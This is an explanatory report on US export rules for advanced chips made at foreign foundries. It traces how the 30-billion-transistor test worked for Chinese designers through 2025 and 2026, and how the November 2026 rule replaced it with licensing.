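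BIS set the limit at 30 billion transistors to leave room for phone processors, and accepted that some accelerators would also fall under it. A data-center chip with the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would reach the lowest 3A090.a threshold, a TPP of 1,600, with only about 8 billion transistors. Apple's A16 phone processor of 2022 has nearly 16 billion. A limit low enough to stop every such accelerator would therefore also have stopped the leading phone processors from designers whose own attestations BIS does not accept.

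The opposite error is also possible. A Chinese designer might order a server processor or network switch chip that has 35 billion transistors but does very little matrix arithmetic. The designer could prove this from the design, but BIS does not accept its proof, so the foundry would need a license. An American or Taiwanese designer of an identical chip could provide a datasheet as proof.

Phone chips are growing as well. Huawei's main phone processor went from 107 square millimeters in the Kirin 9000S to about 140 in the Kirin 9030 two years later. Newer processes also fit more transistors into the same area, which shrinks the die that a foundry can clear by the simple method:

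| Transistors per mm² | Largest die below 30 billion |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 300 mm² |
| 150 million | 200 mm² |
| 200 million | 150 mm² |
| 250 million | 120 mm² |
| 300 million | 100 mm² |

At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a phone chip of 110 square millimeters is far below the limit. At 300 million, its estimated transistor count exceeds the limit, and the foundry has to examine the design file to find out whether the actual count is lower. The area test therefore works best on older processes, where the rule is least needed.

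The higher limits for 2027 and 2029 apply to chips without HBM, which gives phone processors some room to add transistors. If a phone processor had 15.8 billion transistors in 2025 and the count grew 20% a year with each new model, it would stay within the limits through 2030 and pass 40 billion in 2031. At 10% a year, it would pass 40 billion in about 2035. But the higher limits also apply to accelerators without HBM, and one with 40 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of about 7,900.

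### What chipmakers wanted BIS to change

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS its objections on March 14, two months after the rule. BIS had explained its reasoning on some of the same points when it published the rule.

The association asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were far below the limit and unlikely to be used for training AI models. The exemption would have freed many modems and smaller phone chips from the paperwork. But each of the small AI dies in the Shanghai example has about 8 billion transistors, and a foundry that shipped them under the exemption would not have to find out how many ended up in one package.

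The association anticipated part of this problem. It suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, the exemption could exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a direct connection between dies. That would help, but the foundry cannot see HBM that a packaging company adds later, and its contract may forbid it from studying the design to look for a die-to-die connection.

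BIS relied on the trusted designers to limit the rule's burden. It expected that most designers could proceed without a license, because Taiwan and the countries in Groups A:1 and A:5 account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. This may be true for a foundry as a whole, but a Chinese designer of small modems still has to use a packaging company from the approved list for a chip that would not be used in a data center.

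Prototypes raised a narrower problem. Companies often split the cost of trial chips by having small numbers of them made on a shared "multi-project wafer". The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers, or at least to allow each end user up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run without an approved packaging company. Six hundred of the small AI dies would equal about 60 H100s in arithmetic performance, which is trivial compared with the two to three million dies in Sophgo's order. Ten wafers would be a looser limit because they could hold nearly 8,000 such dies if one customer's design filled them.

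The association also wanted to exempt the chips that foundries make to test their own processes. These test chips may go to a packaging company and back without involving a customer, so applying the presumption to them seems to achieve little.

The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count because they do no computing. Foundries add these non-working structures to a layout so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. BIS had told foundries to count "both active and passive" transistors when they use the design file, without mentioning dummies. Whether dummies count would matter only for chips near the limit, which are the chips for which a foundry needs the design file.

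The association wanted subsidiaries of approved packaging companies to be approved too, and asked BIS to accept a parent company's attestation for a plant in a D:5 country such as China. It feared that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. By contrast, CSIS advised even approved companies to consider moving packaging work out of China, and told Chinese designers to switch to approved packaging companies.

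CSIS thought the rule greatly reduced the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips. It was less sure that BIS had the capacity to enforce this rule and the AI Diffusion Rule, though most of its examples concerned the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic if many require a foundry to investigate a customer's owners and managers. The April 2026 postponement, partly to give BIS more time for applications, suggests CSIS had reason to worry.

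The Semiconductor Industry Association's most serious practical objection was about timing. A foundry must have an approved packaging company's attestation about the finished chip before it sends that company the wafers. At that point, the packaging company can attest only to the design it plans to build, and it needs technical details from the foundry to calculate the transistor count.

BIS chose transistor count because the foundry and packaging company could verify it. They can do so once the package exists, but by then the dies have left the foundry. If the packaging company later put four dies into a package instead of three, the rule's quarterly reports would not show it, because those reports cover only chips for authorized designers.

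## 2025 to November 2026: what the transistor-count route let through

### Chinese orders move to approved packaging companies

The foundry rule changed TSMC's dealings with Chinese customers within weeks. TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments* (2025), citing the Chinese news site Ijiwei, reports that from January 31, 2025, TSMC held back chips at 16/14 nm and below from many Chinese designers unless they used a packaging company on the BIS list. Wang reported for DIGITIMES Asia that TSMC also wanted a copy of the packaging company's certification before shipping.

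The November 2024 halt reportedly covered only AI chips and GPUs. Chinese designers feared it would spread to server processors, driving chips and high-end phone chips, according to Macao News' *China's tech firms brace for more restrictions*. The presumption did cover all of these in 2025, but a low enough transistor count overcame it.

Executives at several Chinese design companies confirmed the new requirement to Ijiwei. Companies with an approved packaging partner expected little disruption, while those without one faced severe delays and had to switch packaging companies, as TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025) also records. The delay therefore depended on where a designer had its chips packaged, and hardly at all on what the chips could do. A television chip designer that used a Chinese packaging company was worse off than a designer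 of small AI chips that already used ASE in Taiwan.

TSMC probably lost some of these orders altogether. DIGITIMES Asia's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* raised that possibility soon after the suspension. If a harmless 14 nm order moves to SMIC, SMIC gains a customer and nobody outside China counts the chips' transistors any more.

The number of delayed or lost orders is not public, but TrendForce's *US Export Control Updates Announced on January 16th* (2025) estimated early on that the measures could affect 1 to 3% of TSMC's revenue. Chinese customers provided 9% of that revenue in 2025, so the estimate equals between a ninth and a third of TSMC's Chinese business. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* also expected only a minor effect on TSMC's finances. The effect would have been more serious for a small Chinese designer waiting for its only product.

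BIS allowed companies that only test chips to apply for approved status, which would let them vouch for a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that only the company doing the packaging can verify the transistor count, and it asked BIS to tie the attestation to the packaging step.

### Xiaomi's phone chips at TSMC

Xiaomi's processors are the clearest example of what the rule permitted. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, launched the XRING O1 in May 2025. It did not name the manufacturer, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, but TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identified the die as a TSMC product on a second-generation 3 nm process. The O3, also a 3 nm chip, followed in August 2026. It has 24 billion transistors, up from 19 billion in the O1, according to Cheng's *Xiaomi doubles down on in-house chips with Xring O3, O100,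 and D100*.

Both chips are under the 30-billion-transistor limit. Xiaomi is not subject to the restrictions that cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it could use a far more advanced process than any Chinese foundry offers.

So far Xiaomi has used this access mostly for small runs. The Next Web's *Xiaomi’s new Xring O3 is built at TSMC*, relaying Reuters' sources, reports a target of 200,000 to 300,000 O3 units. Xiaomi had shipped about a million products with XRING chips by then, but only around 150,000 of them were phones. Neither Xiaomi nor TSMC confirmed to Reuters that TSMC makes the O3.

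The O3 is almost too large for a foundry to clear by die area alone. HotHardware's *Xiaomi taps TSMC for 3nm XRing O3 chip with LPDDR6* gives the die area as 133 square millimeters. If the process can fit more than about 226 million transistors into a square millimeter, multiplying that density by the die area gives more than 30 billion transistors, and someone has to use the design file to show that the real number is lower.

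The transistor count would soon have become a problem too. It grew by 26% from the O1 to the O3. Another increase of that size would bring it to about 30 billion, within the 2027 limit of 35 billion. The next would bring it to about 38 billion, which is too many for 2028 under any reading of the gap in the rule.

The O3 is also a surprisingly powerful AI chip. Counterpoint Research's *From Smartphone to AI* (2026) lists its speed as 200 trillion operations per second, with 8-bit data and 4-bit model parameters. Total processing performance (TPP) depends on the bit length of the longer input, so the AI unit alone has a TPP of 1,600. That is five times the TPP of the typical phone chip in the earlier comparison and about two thirds that of Nvidia's H20. If Xiaomi's figure includes the gain from skipping zeros, the O3's TPP is 800.

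With a performance density of about 12, the O3 would fall under 3A090.a if Xiaomi had designed it for data centers. It is exempt because Note 2 excludes chips that are not designed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. In 2023 that note mattered mainly for future phones, but by 2026 a phone chip on the market may depend on it.

The O3 is a poor substitute for an accelerator. It can read about 114 gigabytes per second from memory, which is too slow for large AI models, and Xiaomi is putting it into a folding phone and a tablet. But its TPP and transistor count would be much the same if someone had designed it for a server.

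### Chips for cars and small AI devices

Xiaomi announced the O3 alongside an AI accelerator called the O100 and a driving chip called the D100. According to eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (2026), Reuters reported that TSMC was expected to make both the O100 and the D100, and Xiaomi planned to start using them in 2027. These two chips, like several other products, don't fit the division between phone chips and data-center chips.

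| Chip | Process | Known figures | Under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi O3, for phones | 3 nm | 24 billion transistors, TPP about 1,600 | Overcomes the presumption |
| Xiaomi D100, for cars | 3 nm | 20 processor cores, up to 160 GB of memory | May exceed the limit |
| Xiaomi O100, for AI on devices | 6 nm | Memory bandwidth of 1.22 terabytes per second | Probably overcomes the presumption |
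| ICY Tech, for AI on devices | 8 nm | Runs models of up to 2 billion parameters | Probably overcomes the presumption |
| Network switch chips | Varies | Hardly any matrix arithmetic | Depends on size |
| Mining chips | As advanced as 3 nm | Hardly any matrix arithmetic | Usually overcome the presumption |

The results assume that TSMC packages the chip outside China or that an approved company packages it.

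A driving chip has to interpret camera images in real time, so it needs far more AI computing power than a phone chip. The D100 has twice as many processor cores as the O3 and four times as many cores in its AI unit. If the two chips' cores are similar in size, the D100 probably exceeds the limit of 30 billion transistors. At the O3's density, a die of 166 square millimeters would reach that limit.

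The Next Web's *Xiaomi unveils custom 3nm chip for intelligent driving* points out that Xiaomi has not published the chip's computing speed. This is the figure a regulator needs most. A chip for cars stays outside 3A090 up to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, three times the O3's speed.

The D100 can also be used outside cars. Xiaomi says that one chip can run models with more than 200 billion parameters and that several can work together, according to Cheng. It has already put the D100, O3 and O100 into a prototype desktop computer for AI. A foundry classifying the D100 by use would have to choose between a car and a computer, while the transistor-count test does not depend on use.

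Neither TPP nor the transistor count measures how fast a chip can read from memory. In the O100, Xiaomi bonds a wafer of AI processors directly to two wafers of memory, which lets the chip read 1.22 terabytes per second, more than ten times as much as the O3. A language model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to produce each token, which is roughly a word. A model with 3 billion one-byte parameters could therefore produce at most about 400 tokens per second on this chip. Counterpoint Research reports up to 330, so the memory connection seems to account for most of the chip's speed.

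Memory dies do not count toward the limit, so only the O100's processor die matters. On a 6 nm process, that die could measure about 270 square millimeters, twice the size of the O3, before reaching 30 billion transistors. A chip meant for phones and laptops is unlikely to be that large.

It is harder to say whether the O100 contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the legal sense. BIS's threshold is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and the O100 exceeds it unless its memory covers more than 610 square millimeters. But BIS wrote the definition with separate memory stacks in mind. The answer did not affect the transistor limit in 2025 and 2026. From 2027, however, a chip without HBM could have 35 billion transistors, so a foundry would have had to decide whether the O100's memory counted as HBM.

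ICY Tech, a Beijing company that grew out of a Peking University laboratory, designed a much smaller kind of AI chip for Samsung's 8 nm process. SEMIFIVE (2026), a South Korean design-services company, turned ICY Tech's concept into a manufacturable chip and announced in May that the design was finished. The chip is for devices such as laptops and robots and can summarize or translate text without a network connection.

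It stores data in magnetic memory on the processor die. Storing an entire model of 2 billion parameters on the die at 4 bits each would take 8 billion memory cells. Magnetic memory typically uses one transistor per cell, but SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, uses six, so the same model in SRAM would take 48 billion transistors. Because transistors that store data count toward the limit just as those that do arithmetic do, the SRAM version would be over the limit without being able to do any more arithmetic.

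It is also unclear who counts as the chip's designer, because SEMIFIVE describes the chip as jointly developed. If Samsung treats ICY Tech as the designer, Samsung needs a transistor count, because BIS does not accept a statement from a company based in Beijing. If SEMIFIVE is the designer, its own statement might be enough, since companies based in South Korea can qualify as authorized designers. Nothing suggests that either company misused this ambiguity, but design-services companies are common, and a dishonest buyer would have reason to put one between itself and the foundry.

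### Network switches and mining chips

A network switch chip is clearly a communications chip, since it receives data on many connections and forwards each piece to the right one. In an AI data center, switches let hundreds or thousands of accelerators work on the same model. Huawei depends heavily on switches because its individual processors are weaker than Nvidia's. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend processors.

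A switch does so little matrix arithmetic that its TPP is close to zero, however fast it moves data. BIS had controlled fast links in 2022, but only on the processors themselves, and it dropped that threshold a year later. Under the foundry rule, a Chinese designer could order switch chips without a license if each had fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if all the chips were going into an AI cluster, while chips with more transistors would need a license even for an ordinary office network.

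Huawei could not lawfully order either one from TSMC, because the 2020 rule applies to any chip for Huawei. Patel and colleagues nonetheless wrote in September 2025 that they believed TSMC was making switch chips for Huawei's AI systems through shell companies, and that Huawei was stockpiling the chips. They believed the same of a Huawei server processor on TSMC's 5 nm process. This is much weaker evidence than the die from the Sophgo order, because they present it as their own belief and do not name the shell companies.

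If they are right, the transistor count would have been of little use, because a shell company could report the count, the TPP and the product description accurately and lie only about the buyer. The chips would also help Huawei's AI production, because the switches connect its accelerators and every switch or server processor made in Taiwan leaves more room on SMIC's production lines for Ascend dies.

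A bitcoin-mining chip repeats one fixed calculation, called a hash, which involves hardly any multiplication. The presumption still covers it if it is an advanced logic chip, and BIS provides no exception for mining. But a mining machine usually contains many small chips in separate packages, and the transistors in each package are counted separately. At the O3's density, a 3 nm mining chip could have a die of up to 166 square millimeters and stay within the transistor limit.

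After the halt of November 2024, a buyer had a reason to call an AI chip a mining chip. The foundry rule removed most of that reason, because the label did not affect the transistor count and a small AI chip could pass without being mislabeled.

### Chinese AI chips at TSMC and Samsung

According to The Standard, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters that several Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rules changed on November 19, 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made the chips.

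Samsung had similar customers. Asianet Newsable reports that the Financial Times named Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among them, but did not establish that Samsung had suspended shipments to either. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese designers used independent packaging and testing companies to obtain certain advanced processors without direct US approval.

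BIS had created this route itself, so a designer that used an approved packaging company and stayed under 30 billion transistors was complying with the rule rather than evading it, as long as the chip was also outside 3A090.a. The transistor count only overcomes the presumption and does not change how the chip is classified.

The two conditions together left room for only modest data-center chips. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 7 nm chip reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimeters. Within that area, the thresholds of 2023 allow the following:

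| Use of the chip | TPP allowed |
|---|---|
| Data centers, without notice to BIS | Below 1,600 |
| Data centers, after notifying BIS | Below about 1,780 |
| Phones, cars and other uses | Below 4,800 |

A lawful data-center chip therefore had at most about a tenth of the H100's TPP. The foundry rule prevented Chinese designers from lawfully making an equivalent of the H20, which Nvidia made for China. The H20's TPP and density are low enough, but its 80 billion transistors are too many.

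A chip that used its transistors as effectively as the H100 would cross the data-center threshold with only about 8 billion of them. An approved packaging company could therefore truthfully report a count between 8 billion and the 30 billion limit for a data-center chip that still needed a license, and only an accurate TPP figure would reveal that it needed one.

That figure came from the designer, whose word the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided not to trust. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that meeting one of its conditions would "enhance the credibility" of the designer's statement about performance. A transistor count can do this for a chip with 2 billion transistors, which is too small to be very powerful, but a count of 25 billion is almost no help in judging whether the statement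 is true.

According to the Reuters report, TSMC could check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs, so it did not have to rely entirely on the designer. How closely it checked them is not public.

At least four explanations fit what Reuters and the Financial Times reported:

- The chips were below both limits and needed no license.
- BIS had granted a license.
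- BIS had cleared the chips earlier. The foundry rule exempted items that BIS had released from certain company-specific notices in the previous twelve months, which may include chips that it reviewed after its November 2024 letter to TSMC.
- Someone had given a false figure for performance, a false description of the use or a false name for the buyer.

The first explanation is plausible for small chips that run finished AI models. It is less convincing for a company that wants to compete with Nvidia, because such a company has good reason to want more than a tenth of an H100. The higher limit for other uses would not apply to Kunlun, whose chips are for data centers. ByteDance could have been ordering many kinds of chips.

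A teardown could narrow this down by providing an approximate transistor count, based on the die size and process, and a rough TPP, based on a careful analysis of the arithmetic units. If the TPP was above the threshold and BIS had granted no license or exemption, the shipment would have been a violation. But the teardown would not show who had lied or whether the foundry should have known. Determining that would require the attestations and the companies' correspondence, which are confidential. So far, the public record contains no confirmed case of a false declaration under the foundry rule, but it also contains too little information to conclude that there were none.

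### Memory already inside a package

The controls on HBM had a similar weakness, because they generally excluded memory already packaged with a processor. This exclusion is sensible for most leading AI accelerators, which contain HBM, because 3A090.a already controls them by their performance and separate memory rules would add little. But a package with a weak processor falls outside 3A090.a, even though its memory is just as good as HBM sold alone. The foundry rule required a count of the processor's transistors, but a weak processor easily passes that test.

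Patel and colleagues say that HBM from Samsung reached China after the controls took effect, in packages with chips that did not work. They thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other smuggling.

The analysts estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Their figures suggest that at most 1.6 million stacks came from other suppliers or by other means, including inside packages. That would be enough for about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, compared with the 250,000 to 300,000 that they expected Chinese-made HBM to support in 2026.

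### Unvetted designers and foreign subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended authorized status until December 31, 2026, which let most chip designers in allied countries and Taiwan keep relying on their own datasheets without individual vetting. The bureau expected designers to submit 75 more requests for official opinions in the extra time, which is how they apply for approved status.

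A designer that applied on the last day could remain authorized for another 180 days, until late June 2027. During that time, the foundry had to find out who owned the designer and whether it was acting for someone else. The extra time helped hundreds of ordinary customers, but it also helped any Chinese buyer that could use one of them to conceal its orders.

Openly owned subsidiaries raised a different problem. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend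 To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question a year later, on May 31, 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement had stayed in force throughout. Data-center operators that otherwise followed the rules could, for the time being, keep using the chips they had. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covers computers and other products that contain 3A090.a chips. There is no public figure for how many chips exporters shipped to such subsidiaries during that year because they had misread the rules.

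Under the guidance, a Chinese company gained nothing by ordering from a foundry through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. The subsidiary could not become an authorized designer because its parent was in China, and it needed a license for the same chips as its parent. It could also order any chip that its parent could order without a license, including an AI chip with 29 billion transistors and a datasheet that listed a low TPP.

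## November 2026: the exemption is narrowed for Chinese designers

Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could have an advanced chip made abroad without a license if a foundry or a vetted packaging company attested that the package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this exemption for Chinese designers with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule released on November 16 and effective on November 19. Most of the rule restricts foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A shorter part covers foundries and packaging companies, and it reportedly led TSMC and Samsung to stop shipping some phone processors to Chinese customers.

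This is an interim final rule, which means it applies before the public has commented. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the text.

### What BIS changed for foundries

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips had three other ways to get their computing power. It could rent time on chips in a foreign data center, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. The foundry provisions deal with the last of these.

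BIS amended Note 1 to 3A090.a, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the designer is from China or certain other countries, foundries and packaging companies can no longer overcome this presumption with the foundry's own transistor count or one from an approved packaging company. Only a statement from an approved or authorized designer still works, and Chinese companies cannot get either status.

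BIS also added a license requirement to section 744.23 of its regulations. A foundry or packaging company now needs a license to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

This addition settled a question from the August letter by John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. He wrote that because BIS had decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide license requirement, it was unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC could send unpackaged dies to non-approved designers outside China without checking them. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that he suggested BIS either issue guidance confirming the requirement for foundries or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and amend section 744.23. In November BIS repealed the rule and amended the section.

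But Moolenaar was mainly asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to enforce checks that foundries already had to make, and his letter said that foundries had generally complied. BIS went further when it stopped accepting transistor counts for Chinese designs. BIS says it made the change to give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. It chose to review each case itself rather than lower the limit of 30 billion transistors.

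A Chinese company probably can't avoid the license by having its chips delivered somewhere else. Since 2023 exporters have needed a license to send controlled AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this phrase has always covered chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly, whoever receives them. So if TSMC has to presume that a Chinese company's phone processor is a 3A090.a chip, it needs a license even to send the processor to an assembly plant in India.

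### Which designers and which chips

Published accounts disagree about which designers can no longer use the transistor-count route. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites the rule's preamble, which names designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups cover countries that raise US concerns about national security or missile technology, or that are under a US arms embargo. National Law Review adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Holland & Knight's summary emphasizes a restriction on every designer neither approved nor authorized.

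Separating the two provisions resolves most of the disagreement. The amended Note 1 determines what evidence a foundry can use, depending on the designer's country. The new license requirement depends on the designer's status and applies to chips that fall under 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume fall under it.

| Designer | Evidence that a chip is outside 3A090.a | If the chip is in 3A090.a |
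|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized, mostly from the United States, Taiwan and allied countries | The designer's datasheet | The usual rules for the destination and buyer apply |
| Neither, with no link to the countries in the row below | A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company | License needed for every destination |
| Neither, and located in or owned from D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five added countries | None | License needed for every destination |

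The accounts also conflict on chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Tom's Hardware) reports that foundries can no longer assume such a chip is harmless, even if it has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Vanguard USA quotes regulatory text under which the presumption seems to apply only to chips that meet certain transistor-count criteria.

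For Chinese designers, Tom's Hardware's reading fits the other evidence better. A low transistor count does not help if the foundry can no longer use it as proof, and the reported suspensions include phone processors, which are usually well under the limit. The criteria The Vanguard USA mentions may matter only for designers who can still use a transistor count. The 2025 version of Note 1 also stated the limit backwards in its closing paragraph, so a single phrase from the note is weak evidence of what BIS meant.

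BIS had never exempted phones by name, though some news reports describe the change as the end of an exemption for phone chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, the Financial Times reported that the rule removed exemptions that companies had used to show that chips were for smartphones and other non-AI products. A typical phone processor is still far below the performance thresholds, but TSMC now has no accepted way to prove this if the designer is Chinese.

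In 2025 the Shanghai company in the earlier example could have had its phone processor, its modem and its package of three small AI dies made without a license. Now all four of its orders need one. TSMC has to treat the 7-billion-transistor modem the same way as the 665-square-millimeter AI die. If an American designer ordered an identical modem, the designer's own datasheet would be enough to qualify it for the exemption.

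The rule also affects designers with no connection to China. A start-up in Singapore is not eligible for authorized status, so it has to apply for approved status or get a license for each advanced chip. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers of advanced chips in Israel and other ineligible countries unless BIS has already approved them.

Designers in allied countries may have trouble later, because their authorized status is temporary. A small European company could lose that status if BIS hasn't decided on its application for approved status by mid-2027. Any 3A090.a chip it designs would then need a license even for delivery within Europe, although a foundry could still use a transistor count to clear the company's phone or car chips.

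### Orders on hold

TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers they would pause some deliveries while they applied for US licenses, the Financial Times reported on November 19. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relayed the report, two people familiar with the matter said consumer electronics customers had received the same notice. TSMC makes phone processors for the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The number of affected designs is not public. TSMC told Reuters it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumors. Samsung declined to comment to the Financial Times.

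BIS allowed little time to adjust. According to Morrison Foerster, there is a 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, subject to conditions. An advanced wafer takes months to make, so the grace period would not help most orders in production on November 19.

Reuters described TSMC's internal guidance the next day. TSMC has ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US license, according to two people cited by The Straits Times, though the Financial Times describes the chipmakers, rather than their customers, as the applicants. Affected Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28 and 40 nm processes if the chip has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging. These are good enough for many simple connectivity and control chips, but not for a competitive phone processor.

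The conditions on memory and packaging appear to go beyond the presumption, which does not cover logic chips from ordinary 28 and 40 nm processes. TSMC may want to avoid making a cheap base die that someone else combines with HBM and advanced dies from another foundry. TSMC's guidance also applies to orders that Chinese companies place through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

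Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had put several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed whether they complied. A source told Nikkei that the rule reached far beyond data centers, to smartphone processors and chips for autonomous driving, and would hurt many Asian start-ups. Some of the held orders may not need a license, but a foundry can be fined twice the value of an illegal shipment, so it has good reason to hold orders until it has reviewed them.

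An unnamed industry insider told the Financial Times that the US government would probably approve licenses for consumer phone chips, but that the process could significantly delay manufacturing. This is only one person's expectation, though approving phone chips would fit a policy aimed at AI computing.

On November 20, President Trump said that the United States wanted to sell China only older chips and wouldn't mind selling none, according to HK01's *特朗普稱美僅願售華舊款晶片 台積電被指停供中國16納米以下晶片*. He added that China would make its own chips if the United States did not sell them, and that the two governments were discussing a broad agreement. HK01 does not quote him on phone processors. But the new requirement gives US negotiators something to offer, because BIS can approve licenses for phone chips faster or slower without changing the rule.

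### BIS takes over the judgment

Under the 2025 rule, the foundry or packaging company distinguished phone chips from AI chips by counting transistors. For Chinese designs, US officials now have to make that distinction.

Suppose TSMC applies for a license for the Shanghai company's phone processor. The application describes the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS shares it with other government departments. Under a 1995 executive order, the agencies should resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting some delays, such as waiting for more information from the applicant. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions such as a limit on the number of chips, or refuse it.

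BIS has some advantages over a foundry. It can refuse to decide until it has seen design details that TSMC's contract with the customer may bar TSMC from examining. It receives applications from both TSMC and Samsung, so it could notice a designer ordering similar small dies from each. It also has access to US intelligence about front companies, and it can refuse a license without proving that the customer is lying.

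BIS doesn't automatically gain an independent measurement of the chip. If its officials rely on the datasheet, they rely on the word of the Chinese designer, which BIS has told foundries not to accept.

The timing of the application is also awkward. If the designer applies before production, there is no chip to test, but if it waits for the first chips, it has to pay for masks and wafers without knowing whether it will be allowed to receive them. A large phone company may be able to take that risk with one processor a year, but a small company with a single product may not.

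The number of applications could be large. TSMC made 12,682 products in 2025 and earned 9% of its revenue from customers headquartered in China. If those customers also accounted for 9% of its products, they had about 1,140. If a third of these used processes at 16 nm or below, BIS would have to review about 380 existing designs from TSMC alone, before counting Samsung, next year's chips or designers outside China.

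By comparison, BIS expected 375 additional applications from the 2025 foundry rule. It expected about 1,000 a year from ending the waiver that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese plants, according to KBS World's *Trump Administration Ends Waiver for Samsung, SK hynix Chip Plants in China*. An extra 380 applications would not be unusual, but a complex processor may take longer to assess than a spare part for a machine, and BIS had already needed extra time for designers' applications earlier in 2026.

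A phone maker can lose sales even if the decision comes on time. An application filed on the day the rule took effect would reach the 90-day mark on February 17, 2027. Companies often replace their main phone every year, so a 90-day wait would use up about a quarter of the phone's time on the market.

A license also shifts some of the legal risk away from the foundry. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could be penalized for an illegal export if it misjudged a chip. If BIS approves the shipment, TSMC is much better protected, even if the customer lied, as long as TSMC described the shipment honestly. Some foundries may come to prefer applying for a license, even though it takes longer than judging the chip themselves.

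### The whole node or a product carve-out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the main advocate of starting from the process node. In 2025 it wanted clear, objective rules for foundries, and the node is the technical fact that a customer is least able to deceive a foundry about.

The history of performance thresholds supports this position, since Nvidia designed the A800 and then the H20 to stay below the limits of the time. Redesigning an advanced chip would not avoid a rule based on the process node, because the chip would still have to be made on an advanced node.

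Wrongly holding a phone chip is also easier to correct than wrongly shipping an AI die, because TSMC can release the chip later but can't recall the die, as the Sophgo order showed. Supporters of node-wide licensing can add that phone makers lose only time if BIS approves their applications.

The new rule makes it less useful to lie about the chip, but because BIS applies it according to the designer's nationality, it gives buyers more reason to hide who owns the designer. The Sophgo order would now need a license, because Sophgo is openly Chinese. If Huawei instead used a front company that had obtained authorized status in Taiwan or Europe, the foundry could still accept that company's datasheet.

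The case for a product carve-out has no single leading advocate. It includes the Nikkei source's complaint about phones and cars and the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2025 proposal to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Officials have limited time, and reviewing harmless television chips leaves less of it for suspicious AI chips. A node-wide rule also delays chips made on old 16 nm processes, which could push ordinary orders to SMIC.

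A carve-out's safety would depend on how much computing power fits under its limit. Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 198 per billion transistors. The newer B300 has roughly 260 per billion, based on its 208 billion transistors and the TPP of about 54,000 reported by National Law Review.

| Transistors in the package | TPP at the H100's ratio | TPP at the B300's ratio |
|---|---|---|
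| 6 billion | 1,190 | 1,560 |
| 10 billion | 1,980 | 2,600 |
| 16 billion | 3,170 | 4,150 |
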